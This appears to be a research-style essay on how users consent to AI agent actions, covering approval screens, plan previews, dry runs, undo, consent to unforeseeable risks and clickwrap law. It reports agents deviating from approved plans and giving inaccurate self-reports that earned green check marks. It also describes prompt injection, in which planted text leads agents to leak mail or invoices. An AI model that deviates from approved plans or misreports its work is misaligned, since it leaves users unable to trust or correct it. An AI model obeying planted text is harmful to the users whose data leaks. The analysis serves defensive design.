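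The proposed remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with exactly what the agent is about to send. It also shows the combined effect, in this case that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. A separate recorder, rather than the agent, supplies this information by tracking where each file's contents came from. The screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the restriction, so the user has to judge that herself.

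Hossain and colleagues compared four screens with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Everyone judged six legitimate requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
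| Details, original instruction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger, with the same facts organized around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the evidence that organizing those facts helps further is weak. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, and the analysis wasn't registered in advance. The ledger might have been expected to help most with violations that depended on several linked steps, but for those there were seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each screen.

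The fuller screens also have drawbacks. People took about twice as long with the ledger as with the short description, and they refused more legitimate requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which would be very unusual in ordinary use. If one request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the ledger would prevent about three more unsafe approvals per 1,000 requests than the short description, but it would also lead people to refuse about 58 more legitimate requests. People who rarely saw an unsafe request would probably also become less careful.

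Hossain and colleagues also let the software behind the ledger block actions by itself. When text was planted to mislead the agent, the number of runs out of 120 that ended in an unsafe effect fell from 52 to six for one agent and from 58 to seven for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Both agents used small, older models, and the researchers wrote the test scenarios themselves, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

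The software needs a complete record of what the agent has read and written. When the researchers removed part of the record, the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate runs, because the software blocked everything it couldn't trace. They suggest sending these cases to the user and telling her which evidence is missing. She would see far fewer prompts than someone who approves every action, though she might still have trouble judging a file whose origin the software couldn't establish.

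## What plan previews and dry runs show a user

A user who approves actions one at a time may not see what a job will lead to until most of it is done. Plan previews and dry runs let her judge the whole job, or a large part of it, before the agent makes any lasting changes.

### Four ways to look ahead

A plan preview takes the least work, because the agent only has to write a list of steps. A dry run tries the steps out, either in a simulation or on an isolated copy. A simulation replaces the agent's tools with stand-ins. *POLAR* (2026) gives the example of ToolEmu, which emulates tool calls in a sandbox before an agent goes into use. With an isolated copy, the agent uses working tools on a duplicate of the user's files or mailbox. In a third method, a staged change, the agent does the real work but holds back the final step, for example by leaving an email in the drafts folder.

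| Method | What goes in | What the user sees | Harms that stay invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan preview | Her request and whatever the agent already knows | A list of intended steps | Mistakes in carrying out the steps; anything the agent hasn't read yet |
| Simulated run | The plan, with invented responses from stand-in tools | Each action and its simulated result | Anything real websites do differently |
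| Isolated copy | The plan and a copy of her files or mail | What changed in the copy | Effects on outside services; changes to the originals since the agent copied them |
| Staged change | The real task, up to the last step | The exact message, deletion or payment that awaits her answer | Harm from earlier steps, such as a leak; what happens after release |

Isolation protects only what is outside the copy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies Magentic-UI, a browser agent that works inside a container, a sealed-off environment on the user's computer. The container can keep the agent away from her other files, but the agent can still order a pizza through its browser, so it also has to ask before irreversible actions. Similarly, if an isolated copy of a mailbox contains real mail and the agent has internet access, planted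 text could make the agent leak that mail during the dry run.

Staging can cover several actions at once. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's outside effects until software has checked the whole sequence of actions. This could catch a last step that looks harmless but completes a forbidden result. But many outside services have no way to hold an action for approval. An agent can fill in an airline's payment form and wait for the user, but the fare may rise in the meantime.

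### The Lisbon trip, previewed and rehearsed

Suppose the user who wants a trip to Lisbon has a conference there in May, but her agent has misread the month. If the plan preview includes "fly to Lisbon on 11 June", she can catch the mistake in seconds. The next line, "delete mail older than two years", looks fine, but a dry run on a copy of her mailbox would show that it matches 6,480 messages, including 212 in her "Taxes" folder.

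| Problem | Plan preview | Dry run on a copy, with live web pages but no payments or sending |
|---|---|---|
| The plan has the wrong dates | Shows it | Shows it |
| The plan has the right dates, but the agent clicks the wrong ones | Misses it | Shows it, if she checks the page itself |
| The deletion rule matches thousands of messages | Misses it, unless the agent counts them first | Shows the number and the folders |
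| The page changes before the real booking | Misses it | Misses it |
| The agent meets planted text later | Misses it | Catches it only if the text was already there and had a visible effect |
| The agent sends a message it can't recall | Shows that it plans to send one | Shows the draft, but can't bring it back after the real run |

Agents sometimes click the wrong thing. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study in which an agent's activity list recorded a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th. A user who read only the list would have approved the wrong date.

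The agent can also depart from the preview in the real run. *From Plan to Action* (2026) examines runs in which programming agents violated the plan in their instructions, and tests remedies that include repeating the plan every five steps. Whether the user authorized such a departure depends on the scope of her consent, but a vendor can prevent some departures. For example, the agent could delete exactly the messages on the list she approved, rather than reapply the rule to a mailbox that has changed since the dry run. It could also stop if the fare is higher than the one she saw.

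### When a plan looks right and isn't

A preview helps only if the user notices what is wrong with it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. In a simulated environment, each person worked with an agent on six tasks, including a credit card payment, a flight booking and a trip to Japan. One group left everything to the agent, one could edit its plans, one could correct its actions as it worked, and one could do both. The plans were flawed for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated riskiest and correct for the other three.

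Most people trusted the flawed plans. Only 3% to 27% rightly distrusted them, depending on the task and the group, and being able to edit the plans made no reliable difference. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". Between 75% and 97% rightly trusted the correct plans. Averaged over all six tasks, each group judged about half the plans correctly, the same score a person would get by trusting every plan.

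These scores slightly overstate how gullible people were, because the credit card plan counted as flawed even though the agent still completed that task correctly in 78% of the fully automatic runs. The flaw mattered more in the currency task. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step and the agent carried out only one. Nobody who couldn't edit the plan got a correct result, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did, although the tutorial had covered this kind of error.

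Users also made some good plans worse by editing them. When the task was to set an alarm, the agent succeeded 95% of the time when it worked alone and 75% of the time when users could edit its plan but not its actions. Overall success rates in the four groups ranged from 47% to 56% and did not differ significantly.

Watching the actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The agent succeeded in only 6% of fully automatic runs of this task, compared with 23% when people could correct its actions. Across the experiment, 235 of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result, and nearly half of those failures involved a wrong detail in an action. A user can therefore carefully read and approve a sound plan and still get the wrong booking.

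The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study came out. Current models make fewer planning mistakes, so users should see fewer flawed plans. But they may still miss the ones that remain, since a better model's bad plans may also be more convincing.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, used a somewhat newer model, GPT-4o. They asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms, and arranged for half of GPT-4o's plans to be wrong. People judged 76% of the plans correctly when they saw only the plan and 88% when they also saw an explanation. However, the explanation stated whether the plan was correct, and the researchers had produced it by hand. An agent that fails to detect an error in its plan can't warn the user about it in this way.

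In another version, people could choose a step and have GPT-4o rewrite the plan from there. Accuracy was 69% and trust rose slightly, but neither difference was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, one risk of editable previews is that people may check a plan less carefully after asking for a revision.

### Faster checking and false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran the closest test with a newer model, GPT-5. They studied how people check the record of a finished run, which is also what a user gets from a dry run. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

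In the first study, people used Magentic-UI's ordinary log of steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed.

For the last study, the researchers designed a display that listed what a correct answer required and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked everything to the evidence. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with this display and 271 with the ordinary log, although the study was too small to rule out that the display made no difference. Overall accuracy was 77% with the display and 73% with the log.

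The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they did, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The check marks may explain some of this. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a green mark. A dry-run report would have the same weakness if the agent, rather than separate software, wrote it.

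Programmers show a similar false confidence when automatic tests pass. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete tasks with a coding agent. The instructions said that the tests covered only basic functionality, and some of the agent's code contained a defect that the tests couldn't detect. People failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the researchers showed them the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. A dry run that finds no problems should therefore list what it didn't test, such as whether the hotel's cancellation terms will be the same tomorrow.

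### Where to put the checks

Between a preview at the start and a review at the end, an agent can also stop partway. Zhou and colleagues treat the timing of these stops as a trade-off. Each check takes time, but if the user finds an error only at the end, she has to search the whole history for it and the agent has to redo everything after it. For each possible stopping point, their model estimates

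expected time = confirming + P(no error) × rest of the job + Σ P(first error at step *m*) × (finding it + correcting it + redoing the steps + rest of the job)

where the sum covers every step since the last check. The model works backwards from the end of the job and picks the stops that minimize the total. In a shopping task with eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of success, the chance of no error at all is only about 34% (0.875⁸), so it pays to stop along the way.

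In an experiment with 48 people, these stops cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 participants preferred them to a single check at the end. The stops saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

Every task in the timing comparison contained an error for users to find at the stops. With a more reliable agent, many stops would only add time. The model is also based on the assumption that a user who checks a step will recognize an error there. In the small study that preceded the experiment, people missed an error in 5 of 40 runs, and the other experiments give more reason to doubt this assumption.

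The larger problem for consent is that the model measures only time, so a wrong click that takes ten seconds to redo counts the same whether it opened a menu or bought a ticket. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent is about to buy the wrong $900 ticket, and the user would spot the mistake half the time. A check before payment saves her $9 on average (0.02 × 0.5 × $900), which is well worth twenty seconds, even at the end of the job, where checks save the least time in the model. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. For the Lisbon trip, that would mean one stop before payment and another before any permanent deletion.

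### What undo can and can't restore

If a user can easily reverse a mistake, it matters less that she missed it in the preview. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's actions into reversible ones, which another action can undo exactly; compensable ones, which the agent can make acceptable with some loss; and irreversible ones. Moving a message to the trash is reversible, while buying a ticket is compensable if the agent can cancel it for a fee.

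The paper also counts a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it doesn't help if the email gave a patient's notes to a stranger. A vendor therefore can't classify an action by its tool alone.

Restoring an earlier saved state doesn't solve this problem. It resets data on the agent's side but doesn't undo what the agent did on outside services, as *ACRFence* (2026) explains. It can even make things worse, because an agent restarted from the saved point may repeat those actions. In one case from the paper's survey of 12 agent frameworks, a group of agents ran twice and sent its emails again. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any way to roll back an agent's changes.

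Undo also depends on the user noticing the mistake in time. She can recover her tax folder from the trash only if she looks for it before the trash is emptied. In the experiments, many people were confident in work that was wrong, so they would have had no reason to undo it.

Even if an agent's changes to a user's mailbox can be fully undone, she may not have consented to them. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, uses the term "delegation regret" for a mismatch between what an agent did and what its user had authorized. The students' reactions depended more on whether an action could be undone than on how much was at stake, though the order of the tasks may have influenced this result.

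Users have good reason to ask for fewer prompts when an agent's actions can be undone. A user might let an agent archive, label and sort her mail freely, but require it to ask before it deletes or sends anything. She would have to fix some mistakes in exchange for fewer interruptions. That is sensible if she chooses it, but a vendor that adds an undo button and stops asking for approval has made the choice for her.

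## Consent to risks that no one can foresee

Previews and dry runs help a user only with mistakes that she, or whoever designed the check, can recognize. An agent may also do harm that neither she nor the vendor imagined. Consent can apparently be valid despite some ignorance of the risks, though perhaps not every kind. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* points out that no one knows everything about an experimental vaccine, since trials are meant to find out how safe it is, yet most people think a volunteer can validly agree to receive it.

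### Three kinds of ignorance

A vendor that says "we couldn't have known" after its agent does damage may mean that it didn't know how likely the harm was, what form it would take, or that such a harm was possible. In each case, vendors can tell users something true about the risk.

| What nobody knows | Example | What a vendor could truthfully tell users |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of a known harm | Planted text makes the agent leak bank statements | This can happen. Here is how often it happened in our tests. We don't know how often it happens in ordinary use. |
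| The form a known type of harm will take | Private information gets out by a route nobody has mapped | The agent could disclose anything it can read, including in ways we haven't seen. Here is what it can read. |
| The harm itself | Nobody can give one in advance | The agent may cause a kind of harm we haven't thought of. Here are the limits on what it can reach, and here is how we will tell you what we learn. |

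A vendor that doesn't know the probability of a harm can often still give an upper limit, based on how many test tasks the agent completed without causing that harm. But the limit holds only if customers' tasks resemble the tests, and attackers try to create situations that don't.

Even when nobody can foresee a particular harm, a vendor can tell users how likely its agent's next failure is to be of a new type. Suppose the vendor has sorted 500 failures into types, and ten of those types have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance of a new type at about ten in 500, or 2%. The method assumes that future failures come from the same mix as past ones, so the vendor would have to start counting again after a major update.

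A vendor can limit a loss without knowing what might cause it. A spending limit on the agent's payment card caps what the agent can charge, whether the cause is an ordinary mistake or a failure that nobody has imagined, so telling a user about the limit is much more useful than warning her of "unforeseeable risks".

A risk that no one could foresee can become foreseeable. At one time nobody had thought of prompt injection, but vendors now describe it on their help pages. A vendor that knows about a danger can no longer truthfully call it unforeseeable, even if its probability is still unknown.

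### What researchers must tell volunteers

The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people in the United States, requires researchers to describe any "reasonably foreseeable" risks (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). Where appropriate, they must also state that a treatment or procedure may involve risks that are currently unforeseeable.

A volunteer would learn very little from that sentence alone, but the rule imposes other duties too. Researchers must tell volunteers that they can leave at any time without penalty. Where appropriate, they must promise to pass on significant new findings that might affect a volunteer's willingness to continue. If a study involves more than minimal risk, they must explain whether any compensation or medical treatment is available for injuries. The consent form may not include language that waives volunteers' legal rights or releases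 anyone from liability for negligence.

So the rule treats consent to unknown risks as the start of a relationship in which researchers keep learning and keep the volunteer informed. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, on drug safety monitoring, likewise says that researchers seeking consent should explain a study's uncertainties and the measures meant to prevent and reduce harm. However, the Common Rule doesn't require anyone to pay an injured volunteer, and a study can comply by telling people that no compensation is available.

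### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in London received TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases, in its first trial on humans. Within minutes they began to suffer a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large amounts of signalling molecules, and then multiple organ failure. According to *Living in LALA land?*, some of the men were permanently injured. The dose was a fraction of what had proved safe in macaques.

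People disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. *How Can Institutional Review Boards Best Interpret Preclinical Data?* treats the trial as a possible "black swan". On one theory, the drug did its damage through a type of memory cell that was missing or undeveloped in the laboratory animals. The animal results would not have revealed that difference, so an ethics board might have had no reason to ask about it.

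But scientists already knew that this kind of molecule could make the immune system release inflammatory cytokines. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, lists warnings that the investigators should have taken more seriously. The monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, and the researchers had done too few tests on human cells. On this evidence, TGN1412 caused a known type of harm that was more severe than the investigators had expected. It would have been true to tell the volunteers that the drug might carry unforeseeable risks, but they still wouldn't have known that more laboratory work might have revealed the danger.

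The investigators could have prevented five of the injuries, even without understanding the harm, by giving the drug to one man and waiting a day. But the right to withdraw did not help the volunteers once they had received the drug.

Agent vendors can easily copy the idea of waiting before releasing an update widely. Suppose an update contains an unforeseen flaw that harms one user in ten within a week. Releasing it to all of a vendor's million users at once would harm 100,000 people, while releasing it to 1% of them first and watching for a week would harm about 1,000. Anthropic's pilot of Claude in Chrome and Microsoft's limited preview of its browser agent both began cautiously in this way, but agents also change many times after their first release.

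### The dispute over broad consent

Biobanks, which store tissue and health data for research, face a milder version of the problem because they recruit donors before anyone has planned most of the studies. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) explain in *Broad consent for biobanks is best* that a biobank may supply dozens or hundreds of new projects a year and keep its samples for decades. Asking every donor about every project would use up money meant for research, and losing donors who didn't renew their consent could skew the results.

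Most biobanks therefore rely on broad consent, in which people agree to a range of future uses under stated governance instead of to one described use. Unlike blanket consent, broad consent has limits. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* lists typical ones, such as a ban on commercial use, review by an ethics committee and a right to withdraw.

Critics reply that donors can't give informed consent to studies nobody has thought of. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* reports two versions of this complaint. Hofmann argues that broad consent may tell donors too little about future risks, and Caulfield argues that it gives them no control over their own data.

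The best defence comes from Hansson, who argues in *Ethics and biobanks* that donors need to know everything relevant to their choice, and that critics beg the question when they insist on specific information. If the main risks are the same across many studies, a general description may be enough. Mikkelsen and colleagues add that a donor's main risk is a leak, and that its likelihood depends more on how the biobank stores and shares data than on any one study. A donor can learn about those practices when she enrols. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* calls this consent to governance, because the donor lets a governing group make later decisions for her.

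This is a good answer about risk, but it doesn't address people's values. Mikkelsen and colleagues imagine a donor who agrees to cancer research, assuming it will never involve cloning human tissue. If cloning later becomes a common method, the biobank has no record of her assumption and will probably use her samples. They use this example to criticize a scheme in which donors choose categories of research, but someone who agrees to a wider range of uses is at least as likely to face this problem. Similarly, a user who lets an agent "handle my email" may assume it will never imitate her voice on the phone, and perhaps neither she nor the vendor wrote that down.

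The Common Rule allows broad consent to future research on stored identifiable information and biological samples, within narrow limits. Researchers must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect her consent to permit them. Unless they will give her details of each study, they must warn her that she won't get them and that she might have refused some of the studies. If she declines, an ethics board can't later waive the need for her consent. According to HHS, the US health department, a board must also carry out a limited review when an institution relies on the exemption for storing this material for later research.

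These provisions give vendors little support for a broad "I accept". The rule allows broad consent only for storing and reusing private information and biological samples. Researchers who want to try a new treatment on someone must get ordinary consent. An agent that spends money and sends messages is doing more than reusing stored data, so its user is more like a volunteer receiving a treatment. Hansson's argument does fit agent risks such as weak defences against planted text, which affect many tasks in much the same way and depend on the vendor. It doesn't fit risks that depend on the particular task, such as the agent buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week.

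Dynamic consent instead keeps donors in contact with the biobank through a website or app, where they can follow its work, change their preferences, withdraw, and decide about new studies one at a time. Mikkelsen and colleagues worry that frequent requests would tire people out, and that a donor deciding at home might face pressure from a relative with strong views. The worry about relatives is less useful for comparing ways to use an agent, since people already accept the terms at home. The worry about fatigue applies fully to agents, since Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands after dozens of prompts.

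Mikkelsen and colleagues prefer a "deep" form of broad consent for biobanks. A reviewer would check whether each new study falls within what donors agreed to, and the biobank would keep donors informed for as long as it held their samples. For an agent, this would mean contacting users when its abilities or risks change and leaving ordinary steps to the settings they have already chosen.

### O'Neill on why consent is never fully specific

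The philosopher O'Neill (2003), in *Some limits of informed consent*, calls wholly specific consent "an illusion". She denies that researchers could give everyone fully specific consent forms with enough time and knowledge, though critics of broad consent write as if they could.

O'Neill's argument in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) starts from the observation that consent is a propositional attitude, meaning that a person consents to something under a particular description. Suppose a user lets her agent email her itinerary to the conference organizer, not realizing that the organizer is a former partner she is trying to avoid. "Email the organizer" and "email my former partner" describe the same act, but she agreed to it only under the first description. Consent, O'Neill argues, doesn't transfer even to closely related propositions. Nor does it automatically extend to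 the consequences of an act. The user may agree to send the itinerary without agreeing to reveal where she will be sleeping, even though the email does both.

Every act has countless true descriptions and effects, so no consent form could list them all. If O'Neill is right, a volunteer testing a new drug and a patient having a routine operation differ only in how much their consent leaves out. Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, add that more specific consent isn't always ethically better.

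O'Neill still values consent, mainly as assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. Consent procedures should therefore let people control how much information they receive and withdraw their consent. A vendor that admits what it doesn't know and makes its agent easy to switch off would largely meet this standard.

But a vendor could be honest about a reckless product. O'Neill can accept that the recklessness is still wrong, since she holds that informed consent provides only limited justification for what people do. Her argument also doesn't excuse vague warnings, because a vendor can still list the serious effects it knows about.

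### Steinberg on radical ignorance

O'Neill's argument applies to all consent, including consent to things that never change. In *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, Steinberg (2024) identifies a further problem for consent to AI that keeps changing after people have agreed to use it.

1. People often have to consent before they use an AI product, for example by accepting its terms.
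2. Consent is informed only if people know what they are agreeing to.
3. Some AI can change how it operates over time, so nobody can know at the moment of consent what it will be like later. Steinberg calls this radical ignorance.
4. Informed consent to such AI is therefore impossible.
5. Yet people in some other settings are just as ignorant, and their consent seems to be good.
6. The difference is that, under certain institutional conditions that protect people's autonomy, consent can be valid without being perfectly informed.

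Medicine provides an example of the third step. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* describes systems that keep learning after a hospital installs them. Such a system may develop a bias or lose an ability, and a returning patient may get noticeably different treatment than before. The information she received on her first visit may no longer be enough for informed consent.

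This step in the argument is weaker for today's agents. Anthropic made Claude Code more autonomous by default in August 2026, and it knew about the change before its customers did. A user can't predict what next year's version will do, but the vendor can test that version and tell her before she runs it. Her ignorance of changes like this is temporary, and much of the remedy is to ask for her consent again. Steinberg's problem is harder to avoid with an agent that alters its own behaviour between releases, for instance by building up a memory of past tasks.

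The sixth step raises a question about what the institutions contribute. Suppose two people take the same untested drug after hearing the same honest statement that its effects are unknown, one in a supervised trial and the other after buying it from a dealer. On Steinberg's approach, the trial could supply the conditions that make consent valid, and the sale probably could not. Someone might reply that both people consented equally well, and that the dealer's wrong was to expose a customer to danger without taking care.

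Work in bioethics gives this reply some support. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that many medical decisions are justified by benefit to patients and by justice, and not at all by patient autonomy. In *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, Fyfe and Lanphier (2025) discuss Daniel Villiger's work on treatments that may change the patient herself in ways she can't anticipate, including the argument that such ignorance doesn't necessarily undermine an ethical decision. Perhaps, then, institutions make it acceptable to ask for consent without affecting whether that consent is valid.

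The two views support much the same safeguards. If a vendor has none, Steinberg's view implies that its users may never have validly agreed to the unknown risks, while the other view implies that they did agree but the vendor is still at fault for asking them to.

### Six safeguards, and which agents have them

The safeguards in this table come from research practice. The agent product examples date from 2025 and 2026 and are not a full survey.

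| Safeguard | In research | In current agent products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review | A board must approve the study | Partial: the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the AI Agent Index found no public information on outside testing for 23 of 30 agents |
| Limits on exposure | Low starting doses and few volunteers | Common: Claude in Chrome blocks purchases and permanent deletions; Codex starts in one folder with no network access; Copilot can't use saved passwords |
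| Monitoring | Researchers report injuries to the board | Partial: Anthropic looks for new attacks in real use of Claude in Chrome |
| Re-contact | Researchers pass on significant new findings | Partial: Claude Code showed a notice when its default changed, but doesn't repeat the warning for its most permissive mode as the agent improves |
| Withdrawal | Volunteers can leave without penalty | Uneven: two key presses return Claude Code to Manual, but researchers found no way to revoke a deletion permission inside a Claude Cowork session |
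| Compensation | Volunteers learn in advance whether any is available | Weakest: Anthropic and Google tell users of their browser agents that the user is responsible for its actions |

Limits on exposure are the most dependable of the six against a harm nobody has conceived, because they work even if no one ever identifies it. Independent reviewers are useful, but they can only ask questions that occur to them, which may have limited the ethics board that reviewed the TGN1412 trial. Outside testing of an agent is weaker than review by a research board, because a tester who finds a problem may have no power to stop the release.

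Monitoring usually detects a new kind of harm only after somebody has suffered it, so it protects later users better than the first ones. Vendors learn from those first users' losses how to protect everyone else, which is a fairly strong reason to compensate them. Vendors could reasonably object that it is often hard to prove what an agent caused, and that some users might become careless if they expected to be repaid. A capped fund for new kinds of failure would answer part of this objection, but money can't undo some harms, such as the leak of a medical record.

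Re-contact most directly addresses the problem Steinberg describes. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* proposes replacing a single "I agree" with permissions that evolve with an AI system's capabilities. Tracking who agreed to what can be a burden. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* page says the university's ethics board doesn't plan to use broad consent under the Common Rule, partly because researchers would need a sophisticated tracking system. A software company can track consent more easily because it can automatically record which version and mode each user accepted.

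### What withdrawal can reach

A user who learns of a new danger can withdraw consent, but this offers limited protection because stopping an agent mainly affects what it does next. In *When You Withdraw Permission From an AI Agent, Who Has to Listen?*, the Prindle Institute imagines someone who asks an assistant to arrange a repair visit for an elderly neighbour. The neighbour changes her mind, and the screen shows that the task has stopped. But the contractor already has the work order, and an automated reminder still goes out the next morning.

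How much a user can stop or undo by withdrawing consent depends on who controls the effects. If the user of the travel agent changes her mind on Friday, the vendor can cancel the steps still waiting to run, cut off the agent's access to her inbox, and delete its own copies of her mail. But if the agent sent her passport scan to a stranger on Wednesday, the vendor can only ask the stranger to delete it and cannot check that he did.

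Withdrawing halfway through a task can also cause harm. A user who stops the agent after it has bought a flight but before it has found a hotel may end up worse off than if she had let it finish. Under the Common Rule, research volunteers may similarly need to be told the consequences of leaving a study and the procedure for ending their participation in an orderly way. An agent's stop button could offer a choice between halting everything at once and first canceling whatever the agent still can.

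For either choice to work well, the vendor needs a record of everyone the agent has contacted, every account it has opened and every booking it has made. The Lisbon traveller might need that record to learn that a stranger has her passport scan, and she could then at least write to him.

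## Whether a click makes the user legally responsible for the agent

If a stranger misuses the Lisbon traveller's passport scan, or the airline won't refund a ticket for the wrong month, somebody has to bear the loss. The vendor will probably point to the terms she accepted. Whether those terms determine who that is depends on whether she and the vendor formed a contract, whether a court would enforce the particular term, and whom that term binds.

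A valid contract can contain an unenforceable clause. Even an enforceable clause between a user and a vendor generally doesn't take away the claim of anyone else the agent injures.

### When a click forms a contract

American courts ask whether a reasonable person would have noticed the terms and understood that clicking meant accepting them. Whether the user read them matters much less. In most of the leading cases, a company wanted to send a customer's lawsuit to private arbitration under terms the customer denied accepting.

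In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had clicked a button to download free software, but they could see the link to the licence only if they scrolled down the page. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that they had not agreed to the licence, because a reasonably careful person wouldn't have known it was there. The same court ruled for the company in *Meyer v. Uber* (2017). Spencer Meyer had signed up on his phone, on an uncluttered screen with a notice below the button that creating an account meant agreeing to the linked terms. He said he never noticed it, but the court thought a reasonable smartphone user would have.

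The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, has looked closely at how sign-up screens are designed. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the notice was in tiny grey type, the links barely stood out, and users only had to click a button to continue. The court found that the notice was not reasonably conspicuous and that clicking the button did not unambiguously show agreement. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a customer went through three sign-up screens that all mentioned the terms, and ClassPass still lost by two votes to one. One problem was that a screen described "signing up" as agreeing to the terms, but its button was labelled "Continue". The dissenting judge worried that such fine distinctions would leave companies unsure which designs were safe.

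Clickwrap is the safest design for a vendor because a person who ticks a box beside "I agree to the terms" can hardly deny knowing there were terms. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, using the service also counts as agreement. That clause matters little if the sign-up screen gives clear notice of the terms, but a vendor that relied on it alone would be in much the same position as Netscape.

Companies also change their terms after people have signed up. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) told customers that they didn't need to do anything, and that a new agreement would apply if they kept using the bank's online services after 24 November. But in *Douglas v. United States District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a phone company couldn't bind an existing customer just by posting a revised contract on its website, because he had no duty to keep checking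 for changes. A company that tells its customers in advance has a much better case that the new terms bind them.

### Why courts enforce unread terms

Judges know that hardly anyone opens the terms. But if people could escape a contract by saying they hadn't read it, no company could rely on a signature, and careless customers would have more rights than careful ones. In 1960, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn justified enforcement more realistically, arguing that a person who signs a standard form agrees specifically to the few things the parties discussed, such as the price, and gives blanket assent to the rest, provided it isn't unreasonable or indecent.

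The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) includes a similar limit. A term in a standard form is not part of the contract if the company had reason to believe that the customer would have refused the deal if she had known about the term. This rule would exclude the NameDrop clause about first-born children. It might also help a user whose vendor knew that few customers expected its agent to obey text on a stranger's web page. However, American courts have applied the rule mostly to insurance policies, so relying on it would be risky for a user.

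Unconscionability is the better-known defence. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), the D.C. Circuit described it as the absence of meaningful choice together with terms that unreasonably favour the other side. A shop had sold furniture on credit under a clause that let it take back everything a customer had bought over several years if she missed payments on the latest item. The court sent the case back for a lower court to consider whether to enforce the clause.

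A user could argue that she had no real chance to negotiate the terms and that it is unfair to make her pay for whatever the agent does. The lack of negotiation is easy to show for almost any app. Unfairness is harder to show, because courts regularly accept "as is" terms for cheap software, and she could have used the agent more cautiously or booked the trip herself. Her argument would be strongest if the vendor had known of a serious fault and not told her.

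European consumers can challenge a clause more directly. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a term that the consumer couldn't negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her detriment. Such a term doesn't bind her, even if she ticked the box. The Court of Justice held in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012) that a national court must drop an unfair term and can't rewrite it as a milder one, so a vendor that writes too broad a clause could lose the whole clause.

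The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses a similar test. *Agentic Commerce* (2026), by the law firm Balogun Harold, applies it to online shops' bans on automated tools and questions whether a shop may stop customers from using software to compare and buy for them. As of January 2026, the firm knew of no customer who had challenged such a ban. The same test could apply to a clause that holds the consumer responsible for everything an agent does, even when the vendor is at fault.

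### What the vendors' terms put on the customer

Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all activity under their accounts, including the actions Claude takes for them. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a further warning that actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended." Together, these clauses make users responsible even for actions they never wanted.

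"Responsible" is vague, though. It probably means that the user can't easily claim against Anthropic for a wrong booking. It doesn't mean that she has to compensate other people whenever the agent harms them, because that depends on negligence law, privacy law or whatever other law applies to what the agent did.

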